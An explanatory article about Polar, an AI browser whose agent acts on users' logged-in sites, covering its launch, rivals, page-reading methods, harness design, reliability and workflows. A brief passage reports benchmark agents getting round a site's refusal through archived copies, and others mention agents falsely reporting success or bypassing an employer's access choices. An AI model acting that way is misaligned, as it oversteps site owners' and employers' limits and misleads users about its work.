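# Polar, the AI browser launched by a former Perplexity engineer

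## The launch of Polar and the AI browsers before it

Polar is a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The user types an instruction in plain language, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and fills in forms on websites where the user is already logged in. Polar's homepage, *The AI browser that actually does work for you*, gives the example of finding packaging suppliers, comparing their minimum orders, lead times and materials, and ranking them in the order a buyer should contact them.

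The company Polar introduced its browser of the same name on 29 July 2026 and announced $5.7 million in seed funding. The venture capital firm Madrona led the round, and individual investors included Thomas Dohmke, the former chief executive of the code-hosting service GitHub, and Erik Bernhardsson, the founder of the cloud computing company Modal. The browser is meant for "knowledge workers", people in research, recruiting, sales, marketing and operations who spend most of the day handling information on a screen. They can start for free, and paid plans begin at $20 a month.

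Much of the press coverage led with the career of Kevin Jiang, Polar's chief executive, who had worked on the AI browser Comet at the search company Perplexity. Pal (2026), in *Former Perplexity engineer launches new Polar AI browser*, treated the launch as part of a wider industry shift from AI-powered search toward agents that operate a browser.

Most of what outsiders know about Polar comes from two parties with a financial stake in it, the company and its investor Madrona. The company wrote the launch announcement, which lists a press contact with a Madrona email address. Madrona's investors explained the deal in *Every Sector Will Have a 'Claude Code Moment'*, a post in the newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence. Neither party has published a number of users. Polar reports more than 4.5 million actions in the product's first seven months, with some tasks running for over fifteen hours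 without intervention. It does not define an action, but if the term covers single clicks and keystrokes, as it presumably does, a fairly small number of people could account for the total. At an assumed pace of one action every ten seconds, a fifteen-hour task would contain 5,400 actions, and about 830 such tasks would reach 4.5 million.

### AI browsers, browser agents and Chromium

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model can read the page on the screen, so the user can ask for a summary without copying anything into a chat window. Newer AI browsers can also act on the page through a component called a browser agent. The programmer Simon Willison thinks of AI agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In a browser, the tools are mouse and keyboard actions. The model receives the current page,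 as text or as a picture, and chooses one action, such as clicking a button. The browser carries out the action and sends the model the updated page. This repeats until the model judges the task complete or gets stuck.

According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, Comet tints the browser window while its agent is working. A sidebar lists the actions the agent has taken and includes a box where the user can type further instructions.

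Polar and Comet both run on Chromium, as did OpenAI's browser Atlas. Chromium is the open-source engine behind Google's Chrome and several other browsers, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Anyone can build on open-source code, so a company with three founders does not have to write the hardest part of a browser, which turns a website's code into a working page. Sites that work in Chrome will generally work in its product too. Polar says Chromium is why its agent can work inside the tools and accounts that people already use. Every competitor on Chromium has the same advantage, so whatever sets Polar apart must be in its agent.

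### The founders

Jiang founded Polar with Vishaal Ram and Howard Zhong. Only Jiang came from Perplexity, where, according to Aspiring for Intelligence, he helped build Comet. Ram had been a research engineer at Fundamental Research Labs, an AI company, and Zhong had been a quantitative researcher at the investment firm Citadel. The launch announcement lists the team's background as MIT, Perplexity and "leading quantitative funds".

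Two pages from Tabbit, which makes a competing AI browser, wrongly suggest that all three of Polar's founders came from Perplexity, although only one of them had built an AI browser before. *Polar Browser Review* (2026) has the heading "Founded by Perplexity alumni", but the text below it connects only Jiang with Perplexity and gives the other two backgrounds at MIT and in quantitative funds. *Polar vs Comet* (2026) goes further. Under a heading about "the founding team" moving on, it describes Jiang and his co-founders leaving to build the automation that Comet had hinted at, which would lead readers to think that a group of Comet's developers had broken away to start Polar.

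### From Composer to Polar

According to TechRepublic's *Polar AI Browser Launches With a New Model for Workplace Automation* (2026), the company replaced its earlier agent, Composer, with Polar in May 2026. The seven months to the end of July began around the turn of the year, so the 4.5 million actions almost certainly include some that people ran through Composer. TechRepublic describes the seven months as a period of testing, while the company describes them as months of growth by word of mouth.

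At launch Polar ran only on macOS, a real restriction for a product aimed at companies' sales and recruiting staff, many of whom work on Windows. When Tabbit checked on 13 October 2026, the homepage listed Windows, but the main download button and the one on the pricing page still offered a macOS download. Later that month the homepage still showed "Available for Windows" directly below "Download for macOS". The company evidently has a Windows version, but Tabbit advises buyers to check that it does everything the Mac version does before they switch. Tabbit has an interest in raising the question because it sells its own browser on both systems.

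### How Comet and Atlas fared

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. Comet used Perplexity's search engine by default and had a sidebar assistant that could summarise pages, answer questions and take actions such as booking a hotel, sending an email or buying a product, according to 9to5Mac's *Perplexity launches Comet, its AI-based web browser*. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wanted to turn "entire browsing sessions into single, seamless interactions". At first, only subscribers to Perplexity's $200-a-month Max plan and a selection of people from a waiting list could use it.

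Three months later, Perplexity made Comet free. By then "millions" had joined the waiting list, according to TechCrunch's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser now free; Max users get new 'background assistant'*. Free users got the sidebar assistant, and Max subscribers also got a background assistant. The October release covered Mac and Windows, and an Android version followed on 20 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025).

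OpenAI entered the market on 21 October 2025 with Atlas, a browser that puts ChatGPT beside the page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* offered the browser to all ChatGPT users with a Mac, including free users, and promised versions for Windows and phones. OpenAI released "agent mode", which carries out tasks for the user, only as a preview for paying customers.

OpenAI's Atlas browser lasted less than ten months. In a support notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI announced that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, about thirty days later. The company said it was moving the agent features to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where it would build on what it had learned from Atlas. Users who wanted help inside Chrome could install a ChatGPT extension, a small browser add-on.

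The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) gives a more commercial reason for the closure. It describes a wider consolidation in which OpenAI cut side projects, merged ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop program, and concentrated on office productivity to catch up with Anthropic. The two accounts are broadly compatible. OpenAI kept the agent and a browser of sorts, with tabs, a password manager and automatic form-filling, inside the new desktop program, but stopped asking people to adopt a separate browser. That had been a lot to ask, and James Sun of OpenAI credited early Atlas users with having taken "a leap of faith on a new browser".

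### Jiang's explanation, and some others

At Polar's launch, Jiang told TechCrunch why he thought the first AI browsers had not caught on with the public. According to Shopifreaks' *Polar raises $5.7M led by Madrona for an AI browser* (2026), he argued that people do not book flights or restaurant tables often enough to change their default browser for a program that does the booking. InternetUA's *Хід проти течії. Колишній розробник Perplexity випустив ШІ-браузер для складних завдань* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, adds his view that the first products tried to replace people's default way of searching, and that this did not work for long. His case for Polar is that office work is different because the same tasks keep coming back.

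The argument compares the one-time effort of changing browsers with the time saved at each use. Changing browsers means moving bookmarks and passwords, logging in again and unlearning habits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this takes three hours and that an agent saves fifteen minutes per task. Someone who books four trips a year saves one hour a year and needs three years to break even. A recruiter who delegates one task a day for 230 working days a year breaks even after twelve working days and saves more than 57 hours in the first year. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact numbers because the difference in frequency is so large.

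*Don't Call It A Browser War*, written by analysts at the research firm Forrester when Atlas appeared, gives some support to the consumer half of this argument. Forrester judged that consumers knew little about agents that shop for them and had little appetite for using them. It also reported that only 20% of American online adults who use AI tools for personal purposes say they pay for them. This matters because Comet cost $200 a month for its first three months and Atlas put its agent behind a subscription, so many consumers never had the chance to find out whether an agent was useful to them, which Jiang does not mention. The millions of people on Comet's waiting list showed curiosity rather than a habit, but they make it hard to argue that the public had no interest at all.

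The argument also does not fully fit Polar's own customers. If frequent use justifies the trouble of switching, office workers should be switching. But Jiang told TechCrunch, according to Shopifreaks, that most of Polar's users open it only to run automations and keep another browser as their main one. These users have hardly switched, and consumers could do the same, using Chrome every day and an AI browser for the yearly holiday. Frequency still matters, since people forget programs that they open twice a year and rarely subscribe to them. But it then explains who will bother to install and pay for a second browser, which is a more modest claim than the one about changing defaults.

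Madrona's investors give a different explanation in Aspiring for Intelligence. They describe Atlas, Comet and Microsoft Edge's Copilot Mode as the first signs of a change in how people would use the web, but say that none of them stuck because the models "broke after a few steps". Long tasks are much harder than short ones because each step adds another chance to fail. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task about 82% of the time and a fifty-step task only about 36% of the time. Real agents can often notice an error and go back, so these figures are pessimistic, but the success rate still falls as tasks get longer.

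Evidence from the period supports Madrona's factual claims. *Perplexity Launches Comet, an AI Browser With Built-In Agent and Search Integration* reports that early testers found Comet good at light tasks and poor at complex, multi-step ones. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*. On 24 February 2026, it announced that it had reduced the "laziness" of agent mode, which would now persist longer with tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. Four months after its launch, Atlas still needed improvement at this kind of work, which Polar aims to take over.

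Weak agents do not explain why Atlas closed, however. OpenAI's agents were improving when it shut the browser, and it announced the closure on the same day as a new model, GPT-5.6. A company that had lost faith in browser agents would have dropped the agent, but OpenAI kept the agent and dropped the browser. Madrona's explanation is also the one that best suits an investor in Polar, because it implies that the market already existed and lacked only a product that worked.

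Chrome's hold on its users is an obstacle for new AI browsers. *OpenAI Launches Atlas Browser, Challenging Google's Search Dominance* (2025) reports that Chrome has about 3 billion users and that Google had already begun to build its Gemini models into it. In the same article, Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm The Futurum Group, says Google was also adding AI to Gmail, Docs, Search and Android. Chrome users can therefore get some of what an AI browser offers without installing anything. Opera is an established company, yet its main browser has only about 2 percent of the world market, according to Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin*, which gives some idea of the share a newcomer can hope for. But Ari Paparo, a former Google product director, told Fortune (2025) that AI browsers might benefit from a "window of opportunity", because the antitrust case against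 Google could end with a forced sale of Chrome. When Atlas came out three months later, Axios still counted Chrome among Google's assets, as a place where the company could add its own AI features.

Chrome's hold on users cannot be the whole explanation either. Madrona's list of failures includes Copilot Mode, a feature of Edge, which comes with Windows, so its users did not have to switch browsers. If it still failed to keep users, as the investors assert without giving figures, then early AI browsing had a problem besides distribution.

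The explanations seem to apply to different stages. In 2025, unreliable agents and subscription prices gave consumers little reason to switch browsers, and because people rarely make bookings, even a good agent would have given them only a little more. Chrome's position also made switching difficult. By the summer of 2026 the agents had improved, and OpenAI responded by offering them inside ChatGPT and Chrome. Jiang's argument is more convincing as a reason to choose office customers than as a reason those customers need a separate browser.

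### Competition for the same office users

By the time Polar launched, three competitors had moved toward its customers, office workers. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, bought The Browser Company to turn its AI browser Dia into one for knowledge workers, as Neowin's *Atlassian acquires The Browser Company, creators of Arc browser* explains. OpenAI folded Atlas into ChatGPT Work, its push for office productivity, and Perplexity had released an edition of Comet for companies, called Comet Enterprise. Shopifreaks describes the market as less competitive than a year earlier, with Atlas gone, Comet redirected toward agents and The Browser Company owned by Atlassian. That is true of independent browsers for the general public, but nearly the opposite is true of browsers for office workers.

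The Stockholm start-up Strawberry also released version 1.0 of its AI browser on 26 October 2026, according to *Swedish startup Strawberry launches AI browser for non-technical teams* (Stanciuc, 2026). The browser is for sales, recruiting and marketing teams, three of the groups Polar names in its announcement. Strawberry emphasises that colleagues without technical training can build AI assistants and share them with one another, while Polar's homepage mostly describes an individual saving an instruction and running it again.

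Extensions may be the harder competitors for Polar, because they don't require a new browser. Hall points out in *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend* that OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile, open tabs or signed-in accounts, and that Anthropic's Chrome extension can also work with accounts that are already open. Access to those accounts is a large part of what Polar offers. Polar claims in its announcement that it gets better results than OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of browser agents. Madrona also argues that an agent built into the browser, rather than "bolted on as an extension", can learn over time how its user works.

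That advantage depends on the user working in Polar. The company says on its homepage that Polar performs best as a person's main browser, because it then has the most recent context on their work. A Chrome extension runs in the browser where most people already spend the day. Most of Polar's current users open it when they have a task to hand over, and it can learn only from what they do there.

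## How Polar carries out a task

A task in Polar starts with a request, which the user can type from any open tab. One example on Polar's homepage is a "competitor readout", in which the agent reads rivals' websites, Reddit threads and customer reviews, picks out the complaints, and suggests how the user's company should position itself. Polar can also use the current page or a selection of tabs as context, according to TechRepublic, so someone with a rival's pricing page open does not have to describe it.

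Polar has not published a step-by-step account of what happens next, but its agent presumably follows the usual loop of observing a page, acting on it, and observing again. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents, describes this loop. For the competitor readout, the agent might start by typing a rival's name into a search box. If the resulting page contains reviews, the agent would note the complaints and move on to the next source. If the page is an advertisement, it would go back. Once it has enough material, it writes up the result. A Madrona investor who uses Polar for research gets the findings as a document or a web page, according to Aspiring for Intelligence.

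Each round of the loop requires a call to the model. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, counts each call as one step. On this benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose exactly one action per call, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged about two. GPT-5.4 often predicted what the page would do next, so it could type a query and press Enter without waiting for a new screenshot. This saves time, but the second action is based on a guess about the page rather than a screenshot of it.

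The agent also has to judge when it has finished, and the models of early 2026 were often bad at this. Opus 4.6 most often failed by gathering information until it ran out of steps, without producing the document. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a correct plan and then stopped after a few steps. In the competitor readout, the first mistake would leave the user with dozens of visited pages and no summary. Polar lets users take over from the agent at any time, which helps with both problems if they are watching it work.

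### How an agent reads a page

An agent can receive a page as a screenshot or as text that describes its structure. The text comes from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or from the accessibility tree, a shorter version that browsers maintain for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. *TimeWarp* (2026), a paper on testing web agents, shows an old Wikipedia homepage in each form. The DOM version is full of tags and attributes, while the accessibility tree has short numbered entries that identify a heading or a link and mark whether it is clickable.

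*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a "Total Weight (kg)" text field in a web form. The field's code runs to more than 100 lines, but the accessibility tree represents it with only two entries, a heading and a text box with the reference number 39. The model can reply with an instruction to type into element 39 without having to locate the box on the screen.

This works only as well as the website's code allows. Vardanyan, founder of the browser-agent company FillApp, found that even well-known form builders leave some buttons unlabeled. The tree may also fail to show that a pop-up window covers part of the page, so the agent may try to click a button behind it. Office work often ends in a spreadsheet, but Google Sheets, like Figma and Canva, draws much of its content on a "canvas", a single surface whose individual cells and shapes do not appear in the tree.

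Screenshots do include the canvas, along with everything else a person would see. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, uses only screenshots for its main results because they are available in every application, even those that don't provide clean structural information. But clicking accurately from a screenshot is difficult, since a target such as a day in an online calendar may be only 24 pixels wide. When Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas in October 2025, it behaved like an agent that relied on screenshots, and it sometimes needed several minutes to choose a date. Newer models probably click more accurately.

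Many developers therefore combine the two. Some number the clickable elements on the screenshot so the model can output "click 5". On a crowded calendar, however, the labels overlap and become unreadable. Vardanyan's agent relies mainly on the accessibility tree and adds screenshots selectively. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on telling web agents apart, classifies such mixed agents by the method they mainly use.

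Polar has not said how its agent reads pages. The best clue is its privacy policy, which, according to TechRepublic, allows agent tasks to send screenshots and "page context" to Polar's systems and to model providers. The agent therefore appears to use screenshots at least some of the time. "Page context" could mean the accessibility tree, the page's text, or little more than its title and address. It seems most likely that the agent combines screenshots with the page's text or accessibility tree, because Polar's own browser produces both and each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

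Either way, the agent works from a snapshot of a page that may keep changing. If a banner loads after the screenshot and pushes everything down, a click at the old position will land on something else. Vardanyan lists moving targets and rapidly changing layouts among the things browser agents still handle badly.

### Using the accounts that are already open

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, so the site treats those requests as coming from that person's account. Polar's agent works in the same browser, so the browser sends the same cookie when the agent clicks. The model does not need to see the password or the cookie, since it receives the page that comes back. In its launch announcement, Polar describes the agent as using sites "logged in as" its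 users. The agent can therefore do almost anything on the site that the user can do, unless Polar or the site prevents it.

Polar did not invent this method. BrowserClaw, a free open-source browser, also lets people sign in to their usual sites and then give an outside agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, access to those accounts.

The main alternative is a connector, a dedicated link between an AI product and one application. It exchanges data directly with the application, in labelled fields, rather than through the web page. A connector to a customer database might return 500 contacts in one reply, where a browser agent would go through twenty pages of 25. Connectors also keep working when the application's designers move a button. An administrator can often restrict a connector to certain actions, such as reading contacts without editing them, whereas a logged-in session usually gives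 the agent all the user's rights.

But somebody has to build each connector, and the company that owns the application has to allow it. Madrona's investor complains that sites often block Claude when it does research, and that about once a week a connector has disconnected or does not exist. The investor then has to reconnect it or wait for the IT department. Operating the web page avoids this wait, which helps someone who uses a dozen specialised databases. However, some of the wait exists because the employer wants to decide which programs can read its data, and an agent that uses an employee's session may bypass the employer's decision. Sessions also expire, and a site that asks for a code from the user's phone can halt a long task until the user returns.

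Browser extensions can use the same logged-in sessions. According to VentureBeat's *This browser-based AI wants to kill the worst part of your job*, the start-up Composite has a Chrome extension that monitors how its users work, learns their routines and suggests automations. This is a counterexample to Madrona's claim that an agent has to be built into the browser to learn how a person works.

Access to the page's structure is a better argument for a separate browser. In *Show HN*, a 2025 post on the forum Hacker News, the developers of the open-source AI browser Nxtscape argued that their browser could give an agent structural information that extensions cannot get. But Vardanyan describes a tool called Chrome DevTools MCP, which gives an outside agent Chrome's full accessibility tree without an extension. A separate browser also takes a lot of work to maintain. The Nxtscape developers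 were working with about 15 million lines of Chromium code, and a full build took around three hours on a top-end MacBook.

Some companies instead run the agent's browser on their own servers. The agent can then continue after the user closes the laptop, and it cannot disturb the user's other tabs. But a new browser on a server has no logged-in sessions, so the user has to log in there or hand over cookies, and websites may require extra checks because the login comes from an unfamiliar computer. Opera's AI browser Neon also gives up some of the convenience of existing logins to keep its agent separate from the user's browsing. The agent works in an isolated environment similar to a blank Opera browser, according to the AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry. Polar's cookies generally stay on the user's device, which suggests that its agent browses there too. If so, the computer presumably has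 to stay awake until the task ends.

### The harness, parallel agents and shared memory

Aspiring for Intelligence gives the fullest public description of Polar's architecture. Madrona says recent models made much of the product possible, but credits the "real unlock" to Polar's harness, the software around the models. The harness splits a task into pieces, and several agents work on them in parallel and write to a shared memory. The whole system is part of the browser.

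A harness helps because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Willison puts the usual upper limit at about a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and notes that models frequently score better on benchmarks below 200,000. If each page description took a moderate 5,000 tokens, an agent that kept every description would reach 200,000 tokens after forty pages. A harness can replace old descriptions with short notes, or give part of the task to a subagent, a separate run of the model that starts with an empty context.

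The notes can leave out something important. If a user asks for venues with step-free access and the harness omits this from a subagent's instructions, the subagent may search thoroughly and still return places that some guests cannot enter. The mistake is hard to spot because every later step looks correct.

Vardanyan also argues that architecture matters more than the choice of model. FillApp's agent succeeded on about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% for earlier browser agents and 95.7% for people. This partly supports Madrona's emphasis on the harness. But Vardanyan's company builds this kind of software, and the comparison is with earlier agents, not the same model with a simpler harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the architecture.

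Running agents in parallel mainly saves time. In Odysseys, Opus 4.6 took roughly 30 minutes for 100 steps, or about 18 seconds a step. If a competitor readout covers ten companies and needs 30 steps for each, one agent at that speed would take an hour and a half. Ten agents would take nine minutes, plus the time to combine their findings.

Splitting up the work may also prevent a failure that Jang and colleagues found in tasks with many similar parts. When they asked for a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often got stuck collecting schedules and never reached flights or hotels. Both models scored zero on every task of this kind. The researchers suggested subagents as a remedy but did not test them. Their finding is still better evidence for Polar's design than anything Madrona offers, because they have no stake in the company.

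Parallel work goes wrong when the pieces depend on each other. Two agents in the same account can interfere if, for example, one changes a saved search filter while the other is reading the results. chrome-agent, a tool for controlling Chrome, prevents collisions by giving each agent its own copy of the browser with its own session. Polar could open separate windows, but if its agents all use the user's LinkedIn account, they still share whatever LinkedIn stores there.

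The shared memory lets agents use one another's findings. If one discovers that two rivals have merged, the others can stop researching them separately. Sharing also creates a risk, familiar from databases, that agents will overwrite one another's work. If two agents open the same list of 20 guests, and each adds five names and saves its own copy, the second save erases the first agent's additions without an error message. Software can prevent this by locking the list or merging the changes, but Polar has not said whether its memory does either.

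The AI coding company Cursor used a large group of agents to write a web browser. In its first attempt, agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file, which failed badly, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*. The project eventually produced a browser that displayed pages recognisably, with visible glitches. One of the project's developers told Willison that the aim was to observe how a harness with many agents behaves at scale. So large groups of agents can build something that works, but a shared file alone may not be enough to coordinate them. Some actions in office work, such as sending an email that a client has since read, also can't be reversed the way a bad code change can.

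A note that was correct when an agent wrote it can go out of date. A venue that is free at ten in the morning may be booked by three, and in a fifteen-hour task many notes will be old by the time another agent uses them. Wrong notes are worse in a shared memory than in a single agent's context, because every agent that reads them can repeat the mistake. A well-designed harness would timestamp each note and recheck important facts before acting on them.

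Polar has not disclosed which models it uses, or whether it uses different ones for planning and clicking. It also hasn't said how many agents can run at once, what the memory keeps and for how long, or how the harness determines that a task is complete. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much of Polar's performance comes from its own software and how much from models that its competitors can also buy. Such secrecy is common in this market. The AI Agent Index found no specific documentation for Opera Neon either, and Opera says only that it uses a changing mix of models.

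### Why long tasks are hard

When Ars Technica tested agent mode in Atlas, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes (*OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, 2026). Madrona describes the same weakness in early browser agents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work, which it released in July 2026, can work on a project for hours, so Polar is no longer the only product that promises this.

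If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Opus 4.6 averaged about 81 steps per task in Odysseys. At that length, an agent with a 99% chance of success at each step would complete the whole task only about 44% of the time (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44). To complete it 98% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.975% of the time, or make about one error in 4,000 steps instead of one in 100.

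This calculation illustrates the problem but does not model Polar, because real agents repair some of their errors. If the agent makes an error in one step out of 100 but catches and fixes 90% of its errors, it completes the 81 steps about 92% of the time. If it catches and fixes about 97.5% of its errors, it completes them 98% of the time. Improving an agent's ability to check its work may therefore help as much as making its clicks more accurate.

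Jang and colleagues saw some resourceful workarounds. When a product page failed to display, GPT-5.4 sometimes found the product's details in the page's source code. When a site refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. These workarounds can finish a task that would otherwise fail, but an archived page may show outdated prices, and the site's owner may have blocked access on purpose.

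A harness can also reduce failures by checking work in pieces. If it divides the 81 steps into nine pieces of nine, recognises every failed piece and reruns it once, each piece succeeds about 91% of the time on the first attempt and about 99% within two attempts. All nine then succeed about 93% of the time, compared with 44% without the checks. The improvement comes from detecting failures and trying again, not from splitting the task, because all 81 steps still have to go right. Retrying is safe only if the first attempt has not already changed something.

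### Organising an event

In Madrona's longest example, the investor wanted to hold a happy hour in New York for future start-up founders, a job with "hundreds of sub-tasks" that would normally take days. Aspiring for Intelligence describes Polar doing all of it, including the guest list, the invitations on the event site Luma and a record in Google Sheets. Some of these steps only read information, but others send messages or alter records, which makes trying them again risky.

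| Step | Reads or changes | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Research venues | Reads | A poor shortlist, which the agent can redo |
| Fill in availability forms or email venues | Changes | A venue receives a wrong date or a duplicate enquiry |
| Settle food, drink and capacity | Both, since it involves reading replies and answering them | The host may appear to have agreed to something |
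| Search the web for AI companies and promising people in New York | Reads | The list misses people or includes unsuitable ones |
| Check the names against LinkedIn and the investor's customer database | Reads | The agent confuses two people with the same name |
| Create the event on Luma | Changes | Guests may see wrong details before the host corrects them |
| Send each guest a personal invitation | Changes | The wrong person receives an invitation |
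| Record the invitations in a shared Google Sheet | Changes | Colleagues rely on a wrong record |

The order of the steps limits how much of the work can run in parallel. In Madrona's account, Polar settles the venue before it starts another agent on the guest list, which makes sense because the number of invitations depends on the size of the room. The agents could still research several venues at once, and later several guests, but the whole task has to wait for venues to reply.

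If the agent misreads a venue's capacity, it can safely open the page again, but it can't always safely resend an invitation. Suppose the page freezes after the agent clicks "send," leaving it unclear whether the invitation went out. If the agent tries again, the guest could receive two invitations, and if it moves on, the guest could receive none. The agent should first look for the guest's name in Luma's list of people already invited, an extra step that has to be built into the harness. The Google Sheet would be a less reliable check, since the agent writes to it only after sending.

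Web agent benchmarks may reveal little about this half of the job. Jang and colleagues designed the Odysseys tasks mainly around browsing, searching and comparing, and avoided actions with real effects, such as purchases or form submissions. An agent could do very well on these tasks and still make mistakes with invitations.

The spreadsheet tests how well the agent can operate a canvas. Clicking small cells one by one would be slow and error-prone. In eight Odysseys runs, GPT-5.4 worked more quickly by preparing an entire table and pasting it into a spreadsheet at once, with the columns intact. An agent that logs invitations in a sheet shared with colleagues would also have to avoid pasting over their entries.

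Madrona's account omits how long the event took to organise, how often the investor had to correct the agent, and how many people came. It also omits whether the investor approved the guest list before the invitations went out, while a wrong name could still be removed without consequences.

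## Repeated tasks: schedules, price and the cost of checking

Madrona's happy hour was a single event, but Polar's case for office customers depends on recurring tasks. Users can save a prompt as a workflow and run it at any time, or schedule it to run hourly, daily, weekly or at custom intervals. Polar suggests daily email summaries and recurring LinkedIn outreach as examples, and promises that every run will have the same context.

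Some of Polar's templates suit a schedule better than others. With "Market map", the agent researches what each vendor of AI-native services does, how it is funded and what signs of revenue it shows. An investor might want this every Monday. A product manager might run the competitor readout once a month to catch new complaints about rivals. The template for ranking packaging suppliers is less likely to become a workflow, because few companies choose a new supplier every week.

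When a task is repeated, the user also needs less of the result to be a full description. The first market map has to cover the whole market, but the tenth is useful mainly for showing what has changed since the ninth. *Schedule a Daily Browser Task*, a sample prompt from Browser Use, which sells browser agents, requests a check every weekday at 8 a.m. and a notification only when the user needs to act. Browser Use says the difficulties include comparing today's state with the last run and staying silent when nothing has changed.

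To make that comparison, the agent needs its earlier results. "The same context" could mean that each run starts from the same saved instructions, or that it also includes the results of earlier runs. If it includes only the instructions, the investor gets a complete new map every Monday and has to look for the differences. Polar does keep some memory between tasks. According to Aspiring for Intelligence, Madrona's investor asks at the end of a day or week what is still outstanding and gets a to-do list based on that period's browsing and requests. It is unclear whether scheduled workflows use this memory.

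### Recorded steps and written instructions

Offices automated browser work long before language models could do it. A tool such as Browserflow records a user's steps on a website and replays them. A recording for downloading a supplier's monthly invoice might open the account page, click the third link in the menu and save the file in the top row.

If the supplier moves its invoices to a new "Billing" menu, the recording stops or clicks the wrong link. An agent told to "download the latest invoice" can look for the new location. Unlike the recording, it can also do steps that require reading, such as deciding whether a review contains a complaint.

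This flexibility makes an agent less predictable than a recording. A recording takes the same steps every time, so a user who has tested it knows what it will do until the page changes. An agent may search differently on each run. If it finds 25 vendors one Monday and 31 the next, the investor may conclude that six companies have entered the market, when the agent just used better search terms. The investor can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed list of vendors and asking it to report any others separately.

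The two methods also tend to fail differently. A recording that can't find a button usually stops, and the user notices, but an agent that can't find this month's invoice may download last month's and report success.

Recorded automation can be expensive to set up. In Sacra's *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation*, Mlcoch, whose company sells an AI alternative, says that people without technical skills can pay someone to use UiPath, an established automation product, if they have $50,000. That figure can't apply to every small job, because Browserflow lets people record steps without writing code.

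Where a company does face a bill of that size, the choice depends on volume, because an agent incurs model costs on every run and a recording doesn't. At $1.92 a run, a published model cost discussed below, $50,000 pays for about 26,000 runs. An office that needs one report a day would never reach that number, but one that processes 1,000 identical forms a day would reach it in 26 working days. This comparison leaves out the cost of licences and repairs for the recording, which would favour the agent. Some companies will do best with a recording for the stable steps and an agent for the steps that need judgement.

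### Failures when nobody is watching

At six in the morning, probably nobody is at the screen to take over when the agent gets stuck, and a closed laptop may delay or prevent the run.

Expired logins are the most common problem. Suppose a workflow checks a customer portal every morning and sends a message only if there is a new complaint. One night the portal logs the user out, and the next morning the agent reaches only the login page. If it sends nothing, the user will assume there were no complaints. A short message after every run, such as "checked 14 tickets, none new", would solve this, though the user would get more messages.

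Duplicate messages can occur even when every run works perfectly. If a workflow invites the first 20 suitable candidates in a search to apply for a job, and the search returns the same people the next day, the workflow will invite them all again. The agent needs to keep a record across runs of whom it has contacted and check it before each message. Repeating the same instructions makes this mistake more likely unless they include the check.

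When a web page changes, a repeated task can return a wrong answer that looks plausible. A software company might switch its pricing page from monthly prices to the monthly equivalent of an annual plan, which is often lower. An agent that tracks competitors' prices could then report a 20% cut that never happened. If the workflow saves a screenshot or the exact wording with each number, the user can quickly check a surprising result.

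Small errors also add up. A workflow that updates 50 customer records each working day and gets 2% of them wrong will leave 22 wrong records after a month of 22 working days. Random errors like these are scattered, but a systematic error, such as reading 4 March as 3 April, will recur in every run until someone notices, and other workflows may use the wrong dates in the meantime.

Workflows can also keep running after they are no longer needed. TechRepublic advises companies to make sure administrators can stop scheduled tasks, and to completely remove the sessions and workflows of anyone who leaves. As a precaution, individuals can run a new workflow by hand a few times and read the results closely before scheduling it.

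### Usage figures and customers' accounts

Polar's total of 4.5 million actions is hard to convert into a number of finished tasks. Jang and colleagues tested agents on Odysseys, where each task is graded against a list of requirements. Even the leading agents earned only 1.15% of a task's score per step. At that rate, an agent needs about 87 steps to meet every requirement. If Polar's agent took one action per step and was equally efficient, 4.5 million actions would correspond to about 52,000 tasks, or roughly 245 a day over seven months.

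The estimate is rough, since many office tasks are shorter than those in Odysseys. The total is also an awkward measure of success, because an agent that uses 200 clicks on a job adds four times as much to it as one that finishes the same job in 50.

The current product, which replaced Composer in May, existed for less than three of the seven months. It could still account for more than half of the actions if use grew quickly. The company gives no monthly figures, so outsiders can't tell how fast use grew or how many people kept using the product.

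Runs of more than fifteen hours show that the agent can keep going. "Without intervention" means that nobody stepped in, but the result could still be wrong. For a product that repeats tasks, it would be more informative to know how many workflows are still running after three months and how often users have to correct them.

The homepage carries six testimonials, all chosen by the company. The most concrete comes from Joseph H., managing director of BestRugPlace. He had budgeted to hire one to three people for inventory checks, order tracking and similar work, and says Polar replaced that plan. A project manager at Summit Development uses it for rent rolls (lists of tenants and what they pay) and payment histories. A co-founder of Andera reports daily use in operations, sales and hiring.

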